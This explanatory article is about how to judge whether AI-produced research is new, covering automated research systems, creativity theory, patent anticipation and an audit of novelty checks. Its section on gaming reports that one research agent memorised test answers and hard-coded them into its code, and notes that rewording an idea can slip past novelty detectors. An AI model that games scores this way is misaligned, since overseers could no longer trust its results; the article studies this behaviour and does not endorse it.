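# Telling novelty from recombination in automated research

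## What judging the novelty of automated research involves

In automated research, an AI system does all or most of the work of proposing an idea, testing it and writing up the findings, and sometimes reviews the write-up too. The output may be a paper, a proof, a design or only a hypothesis. Judging its novelty means deciding whether it adds something new or restates or rearranges what people have already published. Editors and patent examiners have long made the same judgment about human work. AI systems make it harder, partly because they have learned from a large share of the written record and can reword an old idea without indicating its source.

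The other difficulty is volume. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents (language models connected to tools and run in a loop) a topic or a whole field to work on, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 programs of experiments. Checking all of it would take one person more than seven months at three working days per item, a guess that Gusev and Bernal Neira think is more likely too low than too high.

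### How an automated research system works

A user of The AI Scientist, the system in Yamada, Lange and colleagues' *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), begins by naming a subfield of machine learning. The system then goes through five steps:

1. It generates ideas. A language model builds up an archive of research directions, each with a title, a reason for finding it interesting and a plan for an experiment.
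2. It checks them for novelty. The model searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea that looks too close to existing work. This step is the novelty check.
3. It runs the work: it writes code, carries out the experiments and plots the results. In its more autonomous mode it tries many versions of the code and carries the best one forward.
4. It writes a paper from its own notes, filling in a conference template section by section, and searches the literature again for work to cite.
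5. It reviews the paper. A language model writes five reviews, and a final pass, in the role of a conference's area chair, turns them into a decision to accept or reject.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the resulting papers to a conference workshop, with the organisers' consent. One scored above the average acceptance threshold. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team thought none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

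*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent criticizes candidate ideas before any experiment starts. The system then checks whether the main experiments support the hypothesis before using more computing time. It ran in public for 417 hours and finished 166 papers at about $1,120 each. *AI4Research*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), lists assessing novelty and significance as a separate task between finding an idea and testing it.

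Old ideas can get into such a system in two ways. One is through its training data, the text that the model learns to predict by adjusting its internal numbers. The trained model contains these numbers but not the original documents, so it can reproduce an idea without any record of whose it was. The training cutoff is the date after which no text was added to the training data.

A system can also learn about earlier work through retrieval, by sending a query to a search engine or database during a run and reading the results. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts simple retrieval from a fixed collection with agents that search, read and revise their queries over many rounds. Retrieval can supply work published after the training cutoff, but if the search misses a paper from last month, the system has no information about it and may propose the same idea as new.

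Evaluators can also use the cutoff. Yamada and colleagues suspected that their automated reviewer might have learned the real decisions on old papers during training, so they tested it on papers from 2025, after the cutoff. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) fell from 69% to 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Who needs the verdict, and what mistakes cost

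A judge of novelty can pass an old idea as new or reject a new one, which is a false alarm. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each mistake occurs. The automated reviewer scored 66% on 2025 papers, the same as human reviewers in an experiment that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference ran in 2021. But the human reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of the papers that should have failed and wrongly rejected 52% of those that should have passed, while the automated reviewer wrongly accepted 52% and wrongly rejected 17%. These verdicts were on whole papers rather than on novelty alone, but a novelty check could have the same problem.

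Whether it is worse to accept an old idea or reject a new one depends on who is using the novelty check. If a new result is worth $10,000 to a developer and an old one is worth nothing, then at the FARS price of $1,120, an idea is worth running whenever the chance that it is new and the run works exceeds 1,120/10,000, or about 11%. A check that required at least a 50% chance would reject many ideas worth running. The developer would see a disappointing paper when an old idea was accepted, but wouldn't notice when a new one was rejected unless someone ran a sample of the rejected ideas.

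Developers have reason to care about novelty itself. Tang and colleagues collected 282 expert reviews of the FARS papers and sorted the praise in them by topic. Reviewers praised novelty least often, in 32% of reviews. But praise for novelty rose more between low-rated and high-rated reviews, from 22% to 54%, than praise for competent experiments, which rose from 53% to 78%. Some of that rise may be a halo effect, since reviewers who like a paper tend to like everything about it.

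Reviewing for journals and funders takes experts' time rather than computing time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that a machine can produce a conference submission for about two dollars, while a careful review takes an expert several hours. A journal that accepts old work as new credits the wrong people, and Yamada and colleagues list uncredited reuse of others' ideas among the risks of their own system. A funder that makes the same mistake pays twice for one answer. Mistaking new work for old keeps a real finding out of print or leaves the research without the money to continue.

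If a patent office grants a patent on something old, the owner gains the legal right to exclude everyone else from what was already public, and competitors must buy a licence or pay to challenge the patent. If the office wrongly refuses a patent, the inventor is left without protection, and rivals have often already learned how the invention works from the published application.

The distinction also matters to people trying to measure how far AI can advance research. They will overstate the pace if they count rearrangements as discoveries, and be unprepared for it if they dismiss real ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira believe that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in fields like theirs, but they concede that they have not reviewed enough of the output to know how much of it holds up, so the size of the advance is a guess until someone does that review.

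### Several questions inside "is it new?"

Suppose a system receives sensor recordings from several thousand beehives and proposes to study them with survival analysis, a standard method in medical statistics for data on the time until an event, such as a relapse. The method can handle patients who have not relapsed when the study ends. In the hives, the event is swarming, and many colonies have not swarmed by the end of the season. The system runs the analysis and reports that colonies swarm earlier in hives that stay warm at night. Is this work new?

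The beehive analysis might be new to the system but already known to others. The philosopher Margaret Boden drew this distinction for human creativity. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. If an agronomist had run the same analysis in 1994, in a thesis that sits undigitised in a university library, the system would be in the girl's position. If the thesis was instead in the training data, the analysis might not be new even to the system.

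A claim that a result is new needs the qualifier "so far as we know." Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that, whether people or agents do the searching, calling a result new means only that they didn't find it in the sources they could reach at the time. A later search of another archive may show that it isn't new.

Researchers who study creativity in language models often set historical novelty aside for this reason. *CreativeBench* (2026) counts a correct solution as psychologically creative if it departs from the model's most likely answer or from the material that went into the problem, which avoids searching all of human history. *Creative Priming* (2026) makes the same choice and goes further, arguing that psychological and historical novelty are converging because models are trained on ever more of what humanity knows. That seems right for old and widely available work. It is less convincing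 for recent work because, as *CreativeBench* points out, training stops at a cutoff while the literature keeps growing, and it fails for anything that never reached the training data. The convergence also doesn't help a journal much, because an answer can be unlikely for a model and still be in a textbook.

The beehive study also has a new result and an old method, if nobody has reported the link with warm nights before. A system could also reach a known result by a new method, such as a second proof of a known theorem. Editors do not require both the method and the result to be new. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) accept a new combination of existing methods as original if it suits the characteristics of the data and the paper explains why the choice of method works. *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (2023), by Leahey, Lee and Funk, distinguished between new methods,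 theories and results. New methods tended to be more disruptive, meaning roughly that later researchers built on them in place of earlier work. New theories tended to be less disruptive, and new results had no robust effect in either direction. A test that gives one score for novelty combines all three kinds.

The analysis may be obvious even if it appears in no archive anyone can search, because some ideas are too obvious for anyone to have written down. A medical statistician who heard the words "time until swarming, and some never swarm" would probably suggest survival analysis within a minute, but a beekeeper probably would not. Whether the analysis is obvious therefore depends on whose knowledge counts as ordinary, which patent law tries to settle by imagining a practitioner of average skill. NeurIPS has a version of this non-obviousness requirement for papers that report negative results.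 Its example is the claim that a linear classifier, which sorts cases with a straight boundary, cannot separate groups whose boundary is curved. The claim is true, important and rigorously provable, but it is not original, because readers either know it or would be unsurprised to hear it.

Judging novelty also involves asking whose idea it was. The system may have thought of using survival analysis unprompted, or its user may have typed "try something that medical statisticians would use". Boden says we would hesitate to credit the twelve-year-old girl if an adult had steered the conversation and supplied one or two of the key ideas. An AI system can get such hints from the prompt, the retrieved papers or its training data, and the finished paper may not show which. Gusev and Bernal Neira think that nobody can reliably reconstruct where an idea came from, since a person can rewrite machine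 output in their own words and a theorem has no wording to watermark. They would judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful, whoever produced them. That may work for science, but a patent has to name an inventor.

None of these answers settles whether the beehive study was worth doing, because something can be new but worthless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of creativity.

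### Why a test of novelty invites gaming

Gaming a test means raising the score without raising the quality that the score is supposed to measure. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Every test of novelty measures a stand-in for it, such as how much the wording of an abstract differs from that of earlier abstracts. As long as authors write without thinking about the test, the stand-in may track novelty well enough. Once the score determines which work gets computing time, publication or money, authors have a reason to produce whatever scores well, and rewording an old idea is usually easier than having a new one.

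Suppose a novelty check wrongly passes one old idea in twenty. If a system rewords an old idea after each rejection and resubmits it, making up to fifty attempts in total, and the check's mistakes are independent, the chance that some version passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice the mistakes will be correlated, so the chance will be lower. But many automated research systems already work by repeatedly generating ideas, scoring them and keeping the best, and this process will find the weak spots in a check even if the designers don't intend it to.

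Research agents already cheat on other kinds of score. In an experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents could see the scorecard for their task but not alter it, so they could cheat only by memorising the answers. One agent wrote the answers into its code in all three of its runs, and the other never did. The experiment covered only a few runs on one task, but it suggests that a test can work for one system and be useless for another.

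Owners can also game a test themselves, by choosing which collection the novelty check searches or by generating a thousand outputs and showing only the ten that scored best. Such selection isn't always dishonest. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting their three papers, and said so. Tang and colleagues released all 166 FARS papers, so readers can see the weak ones too.

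Any test of novelty should be judged on both its accuracy and how much money, time or skill it takes to fool. Its accuracy can be measured by trying it on cases where the answer is already known and counting both the old ideas it passes and the new ones it rejects. A test that does well on these cases may still be easy to fool, because they usually come from authors who had no reason to game it. The difficulty of fooling the test also has to be weighed against what a pass is worth. Having to spend a few dollars on rewording may be enough to deter someone padding a publication list, but not a company that wants a patent.

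## Whether recombination and novelty are opposites

Some sceptics would say that tests of novelty are wasted on AI systems, because a short argument shows that nothing such a system writes can be new:

1. A language model's output is a function of its training data and its prompt.
2. Whatever is a function of existing material is a recombination of that material.
3. Recombination is not genuine novelty.

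The conclusion does follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### What goes into the output

The claim about training data and prompts is roughly true of a chatbot answering from memory. It is less true of a system that runs experiments or analyses fresh data. If the system studying beehives finds that colonies swarm earlier in warm hives, the finding depends on what the bees did, which nobody had written down. If the sceptic counts the sensor recordings as part of the prompt, then every discovery made from data is a rearrangement of that data, and the argument applies to human researchers as much as to AI.

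Proof checking is a harder case, because a proof checker gives no information about the outside world. Its verdicts follow from rules of logic that were probably already in the training data. But nobody has worked out most of those verdicts in advance, and a system that can get them can discard its wrong steps and build on the right ones. Games provide the same kind of feedback. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the Go program AlphaGo played against itself and reached kinds of play that hardly appear in the human record. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from no human games at all. Every possible game of Go can be described as a function of a "prompt" consisting of the rules, so describing AlphaGo Zero's moves that way doesn't show that they weren't new.

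According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, this approach works best when there are explicit criteria for scoring an answer, and less well when people dispute the criteria. So the sceptic's claim remains largely persuasive for a system that proposes ideas about, say, the causes of a war and never tests them.

### Whether people recombine too

The step from "function of existing material" to "recombination" is also doubtful. The product of two thirty-digit numbers is a function of those numbers, but nobody could find it by shuffling their digits. If "recombination" means only that the output depends on the input, then it also covers human researchers, since a chemist's ideas depend on her education, her reading and what has happened in her laboratory.

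Some famous scientists have described their own thinking as recombination. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, quotes Einstein on "combinatorial play" and the mathematician Henri Poincaré on ideas that collided "until pairs interlocked". Recollections like these are weak evidence, since people are not very good at observing how they think. Simonton also reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard analyzed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions and could break down every one into a combination. That is better evidence, although a theory that fits all 200 cases may be loose enough to fit any case.

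The sceptic may answer that people bring something extra, such as understanding or direct experience of the world. If they do, the problem with the machine's output is that it lacks this extra thing, and the fact that the machine recombines is irrelevant.

### Invention as combination

The premise that recombination isn't genuine novelty conflicts with many economists' view that new things come about through recombination. In *Technology*, Felin and Singell trace the economists' view to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1939 that "innovation consists in carrying out new combinations".

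Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modeled economic growth in which researchers make new ideas by pairing old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful new idea can then be used in further pairings. Weitzman's example, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells, is Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his design. Each pairing takes research money and some luck. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to turn a glut of possible ideas into usable form.

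Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, agrees that combination is central but asks what makes some combinations radically new. He says that every technology has a base principle, the idea of using some effect for some purpose. Radar, for example, uses the echo of radio waves off metal objects to find distant aircraft. Arthur counts a technology as radically novel if its principle is new for its purpose. Radar meets this test because people had previously detected approaching aircraft by listening for them. James Watt's steam engine does not, because its separate condenser was a new part in a machine that still worked on Thomas Newcomen's principle, though Arthur adds that such an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention. By this test radar is both a combination and radically new, which is impossible on the sceptic's premise.

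These are mostly theories and chosen examples, whereas Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, examined the US patent record from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty, and create a new code if the existing ones don't cover them. There are now about 161,000 codes. Youn and colleagues treated each code as an element and each patent's set of codes as a combination, so a patent labelled A and B is a new combination if no earlier patent had exactly that set.

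The study found that 77% of the patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870 the number of codes grew along with the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, but the share of patents that introduced a new combination of codes held steady at about 60%. The rest reused an existing combination.

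The slowdown in new codes may be partly an artefact of how examiners assign them. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents, so a technology they first recognised in 1950 can appear in the data under 1880. They may also describe a very strange invention with several old codes. Youn and colleagues add that their data do not show the quality of the inventions. But if recombination ruled out novelty, most of the inventions that the US patent office has accepted as new since 1790 would not be new.

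### Fifty million pairs

Even if people invent by recombining, a machine can't simply try every combination, because there are too many. Suppose a field has 10,000 known elements, such as methods, materials and problems. They form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At the FARS price of $1,120 a paper, investigating every pair would cost about $56 billion. Investigating every triple would cost about $187 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Felin and Singell calculate that if combinations can be any size, just 50 elements yield over a quadrillion of them, and that looking at one a minute would take more than two billion years.

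A quick filter may still leave mostly bad pairs. If one pair in 100,000 is worth having, about 500 of the 50 million pairs are good. A filter that kept all of these but also passed 1% of the rest would let through about 500,000 bad pairs, so only about one in a thousand of the pairs it kept would be good.

So the hard part is selecting good combinations. Boden wrote that a computer could produce novel combinations "till Kingdom come", but that people value a combination only if they can see an intelligible link between its parts. Felin and Singell think economic models of recombination leave out selection. They discuss a 2023 model by Roger Koppl and colleagues, in which the number of new goods depends on how many combinations are possible, what fraction of them people find plausible enough to try, and how often a try succeeds. That fraction depends only on how many elements a combination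 has, so the model can't explain why the Wright brothers didn't try to fly with locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds. Felin and Singell argue that inventors use theories to decide what is worth trying.

Simonton builds selection into a formula for how creative an idea is: (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). *p* is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start, *u* is how useful it proves, and *v* is how far its usefulness was known in advance. An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. A useless combination scores zero however unlikely it was, whereas some bibliometric indicators count rare pairings. The formula doesn't penalise an idea for being a recombination.

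*Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) applies a similar definition to proposals from AI systems. It also applies the theory that discovery involves generating candidates without knowing which will work, then keeping the good ones. Giving the model less information about the task while it generated proposals could make them more creative, presumably because a model told exactly what is wanted tends to give the expected answer. Adding the generation and selection stages to an existing AI research system also improved its discoveries.

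Some systems already do a lot of selecting among ideas. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes an earlier result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Anthropic's model Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches. The mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one.

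A machine could print all fifty million pairs, including "survival analysis, swarming of bees", possibly before anyone had thought of that one. But a beekeeper would learn nothing from the printout. Most of what we normally mean by having the idea is picking out that line and seeing why it would work.

A mathematician who grows up alone with a primer on arithmetic might prove that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved this more than two thousand years ago, so no journal would publish her proof as a new result. But she copied nothing, and her proof is good evidence that she could prove other things, which a student's recital of Euclid would not be. The machine only shuffled a list, yet its printout contains ideas that nobody has had. Knowing how a result came about therefore doesn't tell a judge whether it is historically new.

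### Whether AI can produce new concepts

A sceptic can give up the general argument and defend a narrower claim that is much harder to answer. The claim is that some advances bring new concepts as well as new arrangements of existing ones, and that AI systems don't produce such advances.

The sceptic can put this in terms of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style of thinking. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. Transformational creativity changes the style of thinking itself, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes AlphaGo's famously surprising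 move 37 as exploratory, because it followed the rules of Go. The paper's examples of transformational creativity are relativity, the move from an earth-centred to a sun-centred astronomy, and non-Euclidean geometry.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) points out that the data for such advances were often already available, but the insight was missing. Relativity is a good example. Hendrik Lorentz had published the key equations before Einstein's 1905 paper, but Einstein dropped the assumption that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time.

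*Quo Vadis?* (2026) judged that, as of August 2026, AI systems had made no paradigm-changing discovery comparable to the greatest in the history of science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November doesn't settle whether that has changed. It answers a question Bernhard Riemann asked in 1859, in terms mathematicians already had, and it may or may not contain new concepts they can use elsewhere.

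Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, holds that AI can model all three forms of creativity, including transformation. Her earlier essay describes programs that make random changes to their own rules and breed from the best results. She thought making the transformations was relatively easy, and the hard part was stating our values clearly enough for the program to evaluate the results. So the sceptic has to ask for a rule change that is also worth keeping.

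*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) defines transformational reasoning as changing the rules or assumptions that decide which solutions are admissible. To test for it, a judge could write down what a field accepts as an admissible answer before seeing the system's output, then look for an answer that breaks those rules and still works. Evidence that the old rules were failing would also help. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) proposes a formal sign of such failure, in which the old framework can still fit each group of observations separately but can't fit them all together without conflicts where they overlap. This would show that a field needs a new concept, but not that a system has found it.

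*The Industrialization of Research* suggests a more direct test: give an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and ask whether it can discover special relativity. The training data would have to exclude everything later, since even one later textbook would invalidate the result. The question would also have to avoid hints such as "reconsider what you mean by simultaneous", which would give away most of the answer. A pass would be impressive, but like Boden's girl who had never read *Macbeth*, the system would have produced an idea that was new only to itself. A failure wouldn't prove much either, because nearly all the physicists of 1905 also failed to discover special relativity.

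*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls testing for transformational creativity an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. It says people will most likely recognise such creativity only after the fact, for example when agents start a new programming paradigm or derive a new non-Euclidean geometry. The most convincing evidence would probably be a concept that does not appear in the prompt, the retrieved papers or the training data, and that other researchers use on problems its inventor never considered. That evidence could take years to appear. A system can easily fake a new concept by coining a term, but the term adds no new concept if a reader can replace it with an old one throughout the paper without losing any meaning.

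### How finely to cut the elements

Simonton would not accept that transformation is separate from combination. He says that even special relativity combined existing representations. Thagard (1997), in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations*, likewise counts "sound wave" and "natural selection" as combinations, though each was also a new concept. Whether the sceptic or Simonton is right about a given case depends largely on what they count as the elements being combined.

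Mathematics shows this most clearly. Every formal proof proceeds from axioms by fixed rules, so at that level anyone's proof is a recombination.

The Riemann proof came as roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, recalls moving from a simpler problem to one in which two ideas could be combined, and says Claude supplied a decisive step near the end. The proof can be accurately described by its code or by the ideas behind it, and it is equally new either way.

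The patent figures change in the same way. Youn and colleagues' 161,000 codes fall into 474 broad classes, and in a typical year about 44% of the patents with several codes drew them all from one class. If the classes were the elements, only about 40% of patents would be combinations, by a rough calculation, instead of 77%. The patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, has 24 codes, but 20 of them come from a single class, so it looks narrow when judged by class.

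There is no official list of elements to settle such cases. Felin and Singell compare the problem to counting the things in a room, where someone has to decide whether a crack in the table is a thing. A critic can make any result look derivative by dividing it into small enough elements, and a system's owner can make a reworded idea look like a new whole by using large enough ones.

It is fairer to choose the elements before looking at the output, to use the same ones for human work, and to pick elements that people in the field already had names for. The judge can then ask how much work remained for someone who had those elements. For the beehive study, they are survival analysis and swarming, and a medical statistician might combine them in a minute. Patent examiners and courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a combination was obvious.

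## Whether the result is already in the published record

Before patent examiners ask whether an invention was obvious, they look for a single earlier source that contains all of it. Such a source anticipates the invention, and the inventor can't patent it. *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, sets two conditions for a document to anticipate a claim. The document must disclose every element of the claim, explicitly or inherently, arranged as in the claim, and it must give a person of ordinary skill enough guidance to make the invention without undue experimentation. It doesn't have to show that the invention works, or even mention a use for it.

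Patent examiners can't combine elements from several documents when they judge novelty. The European Patent Office also applies this rule, under its *State of the art under Art. 54(2)*, though it lets examiners combine documents when they judge inventive step. So an invention that takes half its elements from one paper and half from another counts as novel, unless a third paper has already combined them.

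A result can already be in the published record in different words. *In Re Raymond G. Bond* (1990), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, concerned an answering machine that its owner could switch on remotely by letting the phone ring a set number of times. The machine then paused before picking up, so that the owner could hang up without paying for the call. A machine in an earlier patent also paused, because it picked up only on the next ring, though the patent did not present the pause as important. The court held that the earlier machine might anticipate Bond's claim even though the two mechanisms were not identical, and sent the case back for the patent office to decide whether they were equivalent.

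The same reasoning applies to reworded research. Suppose the 1994 thesis on swarming exists, and a system now proposes the beehive study in different words:

| Element | Thesis | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Cox regression on the number of days until a colony swarms | A hazard model of how long each hive lasts before it splits |
| Unfinished cases | Colonies that have not swarmed by October enter as censored | Hives still whole when recording stops stay in the data as incomplete |
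| Suspected cause | Night temperature | Overnight warmth |

The descriptions of the proposal and the thesis share no words except ones like "the" and "of", so a program that compares strings of words would find no match. But Cox regression is a hazard model, and swarming is how a colony splits, so the thesis contains every element of the proposal.

The test for anticipation is easy to pass because it sets a strict standard for rejecting work. A study restricted to hives painted blue would pass if the thesis didn't mention paint. Broad claims are easier to reject, because one example in the record anticipates a claim to the whole class. The thesis on bees would defeat a claim to survival analysis of insect colonies in general. Patent offices can use such a narrow test because they also reject obvious inventions, but automated research systems often have no second test after the novelty check.

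### Experts told to look for copying

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, applied something close to this standard to AI-generated research. Earlier studies, such as one by Si and colleagues, had asked experts how novel and feasible AI ideas were. Gupta and Pruthi instead gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to look for existing work that the documents resembled. Their similarity scale ran from complete originality, through partial overlap and significant borrowing, to paraphrase, where the document's method corresponds one-to-one with existing work.

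The experts put 12 of the 50 documents (24%) in the top two categories, and the researchers who wrote the source papers checked those cases. Another 16 documents (32%) partly overlapped with earlier work. Only a small fraction were completely original. The documents did not acknowledge their sources.

Telling experts to look for copying probably raises the estimate. Experts who expect to find a source search harder, so they find real copies that an ordinary reviewer would miss, but they may also be readier to mistake a loose resemblance for copying. Checking with the source papers' authors partly guards against such mistakes, although those authors may be inclined to see their own work in other people's. The estimate could also be too low, because experts may have missed the sources of some documents they cleared. With a sample of only 50, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from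 about 14% to 37%.

The 24% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for human work. If the same experts, given the same instruction, traced 5% of human proposals to an uncited source, AI systems would have a special problem. If they traced 20%, the problem would mostly be one that science already has. According to a post by Joeran Beel for the Intelligent Systems Group at the University of Siegen, the team behind The AI Scientist made roughly the second argument, replying that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors.

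*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for misattribution that arises from how models generate text, regardless of the researcher's intent. Anticipation in patent law doesn't depend on intent either, since an earlier publication defeats a patent even if the inventor never saw it.

Software did worse than the experts. The documents had already passed the plagiarism detectors built into the systems that wrote them. Gupta and Pruthi then built a set of proposals deliberately copied from published papers, so that they knew the right answers, and tested three kinds of detector on it. One was a language model that searched Semantic Scholar, and another was Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. The third used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They found all three inadequate.

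### A search that finds nothing

A detector can fail because its search never finds the source, or because the model reading the results doesn't recognise it. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found what looks like a search failure. They tested an early version of The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, on energy-efficient recommender systems (software that suggests films or products). Its novelty check could run up to ten Semantic Scholar searches for each idea and read up to ten results from each search.

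Beel and colleagues gave the system two ideas they knew weren't new, and it generated ten more. It labelled all twelve novel. One of its own ideas was micro-batching, an established technique that feeds training data to a model in small groups. One of the supplied ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a recently published way to test models with less computation. The system then wrote a paper about e-fold cross-validation without citing any of the earlier papers on it, although they used that exact name and were on Semantic Scholar.

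Beel and colleagues attribute the errors to keyword matching without deeper reading of the literature. That would explain why a search misses an idea under another name, but not the e-fold case, where searching for the name itself should have worked. Either the system's queries left the name out or the model disregarded the results. The test covered only twelve ideas on one topic, with a model from May 2024. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally labelled an idea as not novel.

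Finding the source has since become a separate research problem. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a shared task on machine-generated plagiarism, with entries that combine keyword search and embeddings.

### Checking one claim at a time

Even very original papers contain parts that aren't new, so a verdict on a whole proposal can hide which part is old. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built a check called ClaimNov that compares a proposal with earlier work claim by claim. A claim here is a contribution that authors would list in an introduction, not a legal claim. The check has four steps:

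1. It extracts the claims. A small language model lists between one and four contributions and sorts them into problems, methods, resources (such as datasets) and results. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the reference pool, the set of earlier works that the check compares the proposal with.
2. It retrieves earlier claims. For each new claim, an embedding search finds the nearest claims of the same type, at most one per paper and between 10 and 40 in all if the pool has that many.
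3. It scores coverage. The small model rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. It gives a verdict. A stronger model reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the abstracts, and decides whether any one paper already does substantially what the proposal describes. If so, it names the paper and the claims that the paper establishes.

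ClaimNov also calculates a novelty score. It converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving each match half the weight of the one before. Suppose it finds three earlier claims for the beehive study's method, rated 4, 3 and 3. These become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and the coverage is (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.64. The novelty of the claim is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The proposal's score is a weighted average over all its claims, with problems weighted most and resources least.

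If one earlier claim covers the new one completely and nine others are unrelated, this formula gives a coverage of only about 0.5, so an exact copy of a paper looks half new when no other earlier paper is similar. That may be one reason Liu and colleagues found no good pass mark for the score. The verdict comes from the stronger model instead.

That model's instructions are close to the rule of anticipation, because a single paper has to contain both the core problem and the core approach, but they allow more of the details to be missing. A proposal whose core is old fails even if its side claims are new, so the beehive study would still fail despite the blue paint. The drawback is that a person or a model now has to decide what the core is.

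### The audit of existing checks

Liu and colleagues built four sets of proposals for testing novelty checks, 1,060 in total:

- **Disguised papers.** They took 100 papers selected as spotlights at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and had a model rewrite each as a new proposal at four levels of disguise. The first level changed "we did" to "we propose". The second paraphrased everything. The third also changed the motivation and the order of the contributions. The fourth started from a different theory, dropped names and specific numbers, and aimed to look unrelated to a hurried reader. Five papers had no usable pool, which left 380 disguises.
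- **Later-realized ideas.** A model generated 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. Liu and colleagues kept 400 for which another model found at least one contribution in papers from after March 2026 and none in the earlier pool. A good check should pass these.
- **Disputed claims.** These are 160 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, rewritten as proposals. In each case a reviewer had objected that some contribution already existed in a particular earlier paper. A good check should find that paper without necessarily rejecting the whole proposal.
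- **Hybrids.** These are 100 of the later-realized ideas, each with one contribution from a known paper added. A good check should keep the proposal and name the paper.

They compared ClaimNov with seven older novelty checks. Two came from versions of The AI Scientist, one from Si and colleagues' study, and two from CoI-Agent and ResearchAgent, which generate research ideas. The other two were ARC, which compares keywords, and ScholarEval, which scores a proposal against related papers. All except ARC used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the final judge.

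| Check | Disguises rejected, of 380 | Disguises rejected with the source removed, of 380 | Later-realized ideas rejected | Hybrids kept, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
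| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 100 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |

Most of the older checks either miss disguised papers or reject too many other proposals. Si and colleagues' filter caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected 359 of the same proposals when the source paper was no longer there to find, because it rejected almost anything that had related work. ARC and ScholarEval never raised a false alarm because they rejected almost nothing. ScholarEval comes without a pass mark, but with the best one that Liu and colleagues could find, it caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-realized ideas. ARC caught 90 of 100 disguises at the first level of disguise and none at the other three, which shows that a little rewording is enough to beat a text match.

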